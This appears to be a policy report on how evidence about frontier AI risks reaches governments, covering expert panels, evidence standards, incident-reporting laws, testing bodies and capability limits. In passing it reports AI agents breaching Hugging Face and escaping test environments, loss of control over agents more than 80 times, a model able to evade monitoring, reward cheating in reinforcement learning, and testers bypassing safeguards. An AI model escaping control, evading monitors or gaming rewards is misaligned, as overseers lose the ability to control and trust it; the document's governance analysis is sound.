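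Evidence that the international report has changed legislation may be rare because the report makes no policy recommendations. A government can accept every finding and still pass a strict law, a weak one or none. California's working group didn't endorse a bill either, but it gave drafting advice to a governor who could sign one, while a bill was before the legislature. That meets several of Carol Weiss's conditions for evidence to change a decision. The international report's readers work in dozens of capitals and face different decisions at different times.

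The International AI Safety Report is more likely to change how officials think about AI risks than to lead directly to legislation. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright that the first edition had covered. Officials who read it may come to see frontier risks as a separate problem that needs its own laws. But an annual report can't keep officials informed of new developments as they happen. Two months after the 2026 edition, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and American officials responded to the model's capabilities. The report could at most have helped them understand the announcement.

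In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the international report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but says it mainly records where experts already agree and disagree. There is no established process for experts to work through their disagreements and perhaps settle some. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try. Its size and reputation would help, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies, which he acknowledges could be a concern.

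### The UN panel and the price of independence

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. Its 40 experts are supposed to produce a report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, which get less scientific review. Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leads the panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

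Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Developing countries wanted a way to give the panel administrative guidance and a larger part in nominating its experts, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution left much of this vague, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the panel's rules.

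Member governments of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, set its procedures and approve its summaries. This takes years and exposes scientists to political pressure, but governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. The AI panel can work faster and publish findings that governments dislike, but those governments can then say they never agreed to the questions, methods or wording. European governments found it harder to make that objection about acid rain, because each had mapped the sensitivity of its own soils and lakes.

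For now the AI panel probably has the better arrangement. Line-by-line approval is most useful when governments are about to negotiate binding cuts and need a common set of facts. No comparable treaty on frontier AI is close, and the technology changes so quickly that an assessment that took six years would be out of date before governments approved it. If governments do start negotiating limits on AI, they may want more control over the panel, and the scientists may have to accept some of it.

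Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. These four may know things that outsiders don't, and they can't outvote the other 36, but their presence gives critics an easy objection to any conclusion that suits the companies. The panel also needs the attention of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and Bommasani warned that Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize its role.

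### How much proof should a government require?

Expert reports can gather evidence, but they can't settle how much of it a legislature needs before acting. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is hard to avoid, because a government that always waits for conclusive results will be regulating the previous generation of models.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong proof before acting leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a chatbot's openly racist statements, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to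 detect. Finally, a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart: one from a 1965 congressional hearing on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

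The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but not evidence that the 2024 letter was wrong. People remember tobacco because the danger was real, but they have no disaster to remember when a demand for evidence prevents a useless rule. In 1977, for example, American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists eventually concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to humans, and Congress removed the label in 2000.

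Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and document the results. They say weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. Without a legal duty to document risks, a company may prefer not to record its concerns, since the records could later help someone sue. The paper lists 15 suitable measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

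The articles Casper and colleagues criticize include a 2024 piece by Bommasani and 16 others, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues said its milestones were too vague to act on, and found that five of its authors, including Li, had company links that it did not list. An update later acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

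The two camps agree on more than their quarrel suggests. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, and remark that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. They too cite the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels as reasons for governments to require disclosure and independent checks. Both camps want whistleblower protections, incident reports and outside evaluation. Bommasani and Casper are both in the writing group for the 2026 international report.

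Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules because the worst likely result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules that cover the wrong developers. Bommasani and colleagues also want officials to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for old problems, but someone has to measure the added danger. If officials may not act until researchers have measured it, marginal risk can become the kind of demand for proof that Casper and colleagues fear.

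### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that a government may soon know much more and will find a bad law hard to undo. SB 1047 would have identified dangerous models partly by how much they cost to train. Within months of the veto, developers were getting large improvements by letting models compute more while answering, and DeepSeek had shown that a capable model could cost less to train. A legislature that had waited six months would have known that training cost was becoming a less reliable measure of danger.

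An early rule can also do harm while it lasts, by delaying useful products in medicine or science, burdening small companies more than large ones, or reassuring the public about the wrong threat, as Newsom feared. While legislators wait, courts can still apply existing rules on fraud, negligence and computer crime to AI. Some sceptics, such as the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI mean little, because there are no past cases to check them against.

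Even process rules can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. They add that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, so a government may pay for a reporting system that gives it little information.

This argument works when the harm in the meantime would be limited and somebody is collecting the missing evidence. It is weakest for a danger that could arrive suddenly and be irreversible. It is also a better argument against bans and licences than against modest reporting requirements. Congress took a similar approach to saccharin when it put off the ban but kept the warning label and paid for research.

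### Same evidence, opposite decisions

Two officials can agree on every fact and still be right to decide differently. Suppose both read the same report and believe there is a 30 percent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous enough to cause a major attack. They must decide whether to keep it off the market for a year. If they block it and it is safe, they have acted on a false alarm and the country loses a year of benefits. If they allow it and it is dangerous, they have missed a danger.

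Call the probability of danger *p*, the loss from a false alarm *F* and the loss from a missed danger *M*. Assuming that the restriction would prevent the attack, an official who wants to minimise expected losses should act when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). The first official considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second expects the model to save many lives in hospitals, and considers a missed danger only one and a half times as bad.

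| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from acting | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 |
| Better decision | Act | Wait |

Two officials can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to act, if one should act when the probability of danger is above 10 percent and the other only when it is above 40 percent. A new study that raised the probability to 50 percent would lead both to act, but one that raised it from 30 to 35 percent would change neither decision, however good the research. An official who asks for more evidence should therefore be able to say what result would be enough.

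The second official still has a good reason to accept a less burdensome rule. Suppose a law requiring incident reports would cause a loss of only 0.02 if the model is safe, and would prevent a tenth of the loss, or 0.15, if it is dangerous. By the second official's weights, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 from adopting the law and 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 from rejecting it. This official should vote against the ban and for the reporting law. The reports might later supply the evidence that justifies a ban.

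## Which rules and institutions make a finding harder to ignore?

A law that requires incident reports produces evidence, but the agency that receives a report may do nothing with it. Some institutions try to prevent this by requiring someone to respond to a finding, disclose it or act on it. A duty to respond is the mildest of these requirements and has one of the longest track records.

### A duty to reply

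The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each one within 90 days. The department must say whether it will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and explain any refusal. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks for replies within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The board then follows each recommendation until it closes the file, usually after several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

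This duty is much weaker than the English health service's obligation to fund the drugs that NICE recommends, because a department can comply by refusing and giving its reasons. Still, according to NTSB, the board had made more than 14,900 recommendations by 2019, and recipients had acted favourably on over 80 percent of them. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. The figures vary so little that each probably covers all earlier years as well.

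These rates don't show how much the duty to reply achieves. They include companies and local governments, which have no such legal duty, and some recipients would have made the changes anyway. The board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, as NTSB's *Status Explanation* describes, and it can choose recommendations it expects people to accept. A recommendation for a new warning label counts as much as one for new equipment for every railway. NTSB says it does no formal studies of what its recommendations cost or achieve.

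Governments and companies can take decades to carry out the most expensive recommendations. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board began calling for systems that automatically stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress didn't require railways to install them until 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished in 2020. Decades of correspondence hadn't been enough to get such an expensive system installed, but because of it Congress had a proposal ready.

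A similar duty would place little burden on an AI developer. If OpenAI had required someone with the power to stop a test to answer each tester's warning in writing, the warnings its staff raised in May and June 2026 might have reached the right managers before the Hugging Face breach. The managers could still have decided to continue, but they would have had to write down why.

### Duties to report an incident

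California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly similar | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
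| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
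| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

California's deadlines appear in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's fines in a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, and the European ones in a guide by another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for the first year, as Tech Policy Press explains.

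The Hugging Face breach was the first prominent test of these laws. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these.

OpenAI did disclose the breach to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the European rules covered it but may not cover future incidents. The act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so an agent's escape from its test environment could fall outside the definition if it does no damage. Yet managers are most likely to dismiss harmless escapes, if Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses are a guide.

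The AI Office does not seem to have made any public decision in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and no public decision is known to have followed from a report under California's SB 53. In California, the lack of a known decision is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

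California did respond to the breach, but through other routes:

- In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
- In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
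- The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that month and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, withheld details from investigators, and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. If the number is right, an investigator with a subpoena learned something important that the state's incident-reporting system apparently had not required anyone to report.

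### A duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They may not lie about their compliance, and every three months they must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. So a company now risks a fine, as well as embarrassment, if it ignores a test result that it must act on under its own framework.

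But the company still writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days. The law therefore wouldn't prevent a change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. A developer can also avoid violations by writing vague rules. Making promises enforceable may even encourage companies to promise less, although a modest promise enforceable in court may be worth more than an ambitious one the company can drop.

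State officials could reduce this problem by specifying how detailed a framework must be. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list this in *Trust but Verify* as one of the choices California still has to make. They also want the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Setting such requirements may be easier in New York, where a new office can write binding rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

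### Testers with access and testers with power

The UK AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and often tests models before their release, but it is not a regulator. It can tell the developer what it found, advise ministers and publish some of its results. It can't demand access to a model, require the developer to respond to its findings or delay a release. OpenAI was therefore free to release GPT-6 Astra, and did so, after the institute found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

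Developers do act on some of the institute's findings, especially when there is something specific to fix. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a general way to get past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of its defences as a result. Findings from private testers can also lead to changes. In October 2026 outside testers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI widened the monitoring.

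The EU's AI Office has the powers the British institute lacks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating steps, in which the office can demand documents, then access to a model for testing, and finally changes to the model or its withdrawal. But the unit that would use these powers had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. It will probably have to rely heavily on tests the companies run themselves.

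Even a private tester with generous access may be unable to show anyone else the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but a legislator who doubts those conclusions has to trust METR. Giving a government body the unredacted version would help if that body had staff who could assess it.

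### Who has to prove what?

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only once adequate safeguards are in place (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer at the limit would have to stop there unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate.

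The agreement would need a measure that works for every company's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Companies could agree not to go below 8 until they could monitor such models reliably.

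Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in response and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could hold its model's perplexity at 8 and still make it much better at hacking. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That shift would be bad, since OpenAI found it had been rewarding its agents for cheating during reinforcement learning.

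Perplexity may still be better than training compute, the measure that many laws use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity because developers keep learning to build better models with the same amount of compute. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, and Pachocki suggested using other measurements too.

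Anthropic's draft bill for Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

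If testers thought there was a 20 percent chance that a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe within two years, agreed limits would require the developer to delay the release until it had better safeguards. A judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release, because the danger is neither proven nor imminent. The model might have been on sale for months by the time the government could prove its case.

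A court protects developers from arbitrary decisions, which matters because in June 2026 the government took two of Anthropic's models offline without specifying the threat. A law could let an agency delay a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence, then require a judge's approval for any longer delay. No court would enforce the agreed limits, however, so they depend on every leading company joining and staying in. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it did not expect rivals to pause too.

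### Do these duties reward not looking?

If a dangerous finding triggers an expensive duty, a developer can avoid the expense by skipping a test, running a weak one, or telling staff not to write down their suspicions. GovAI similarly criticized Anthropic's old policy for giving the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

An invented example shows how large the incentive to skip a test could be. A developer thinks a thorough test has a 30 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability, which would force a delay costing $500 million. The expected cost of running the test is therefore $150 million. If the maximum fine for skipping it is $1 million, the developer saves money by skipping it even if regulators are certain to find out. If the fine were instead 3 percent of turnover, a developer with a turnover of $30 billion would face a fine of $900 million, and skipping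 the test would cost more on average than running it if the chance of getting caught were above one in six. Real managers also care about lawsuits, their reputation and the harm itself, so many would run the test even if the fine were small.

American chemical companies provide some evidence that the worry is realistic. Since 1977 they have had to tell the EPA when they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered limited penalties to companies that handed over studies they should have submitted earlier, and it received more than 10,000 reports. These companies had failed to report what they found, rather than failed to look, but a rule that punishes bad news can lead to either.

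One remedy is to make testing compulsory. The EU requires evaluations of the most capable models, and SB 53 requires regular assessments of risks from internal use. A developer could still choose an easy test, so somebody has to check the quality of the testing.

A better remedy is to treat not knowing whether a model is dangerous like a bad test result, as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 did. Skipping the test would not have let the company avoid the stronger safeguards, while a thorough test might have shown that they were unnecessary. The drawback is that developers may adopt safeguards they don't need.

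Governments can also make it safer to report bad news. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. California's suit against OpenAI may discourage AI developers from reporting, because Bonta uses the company's own count of more than 80 incidents against it. A rival that monitored its agents badly would have had fewer incidents to report. Regulators could avoid this problem by punishing companies for poor monitoring or concealment rather than for the number of incidents they report.

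Finally, a developer gains less from not looking for a problem if somebody else is likely to find it. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too. But outsiders can't easily notice a problem that stays inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and to let them report incidents. The arrangement would be voluntary, however, so a developer with more to hide could decline to do the same.
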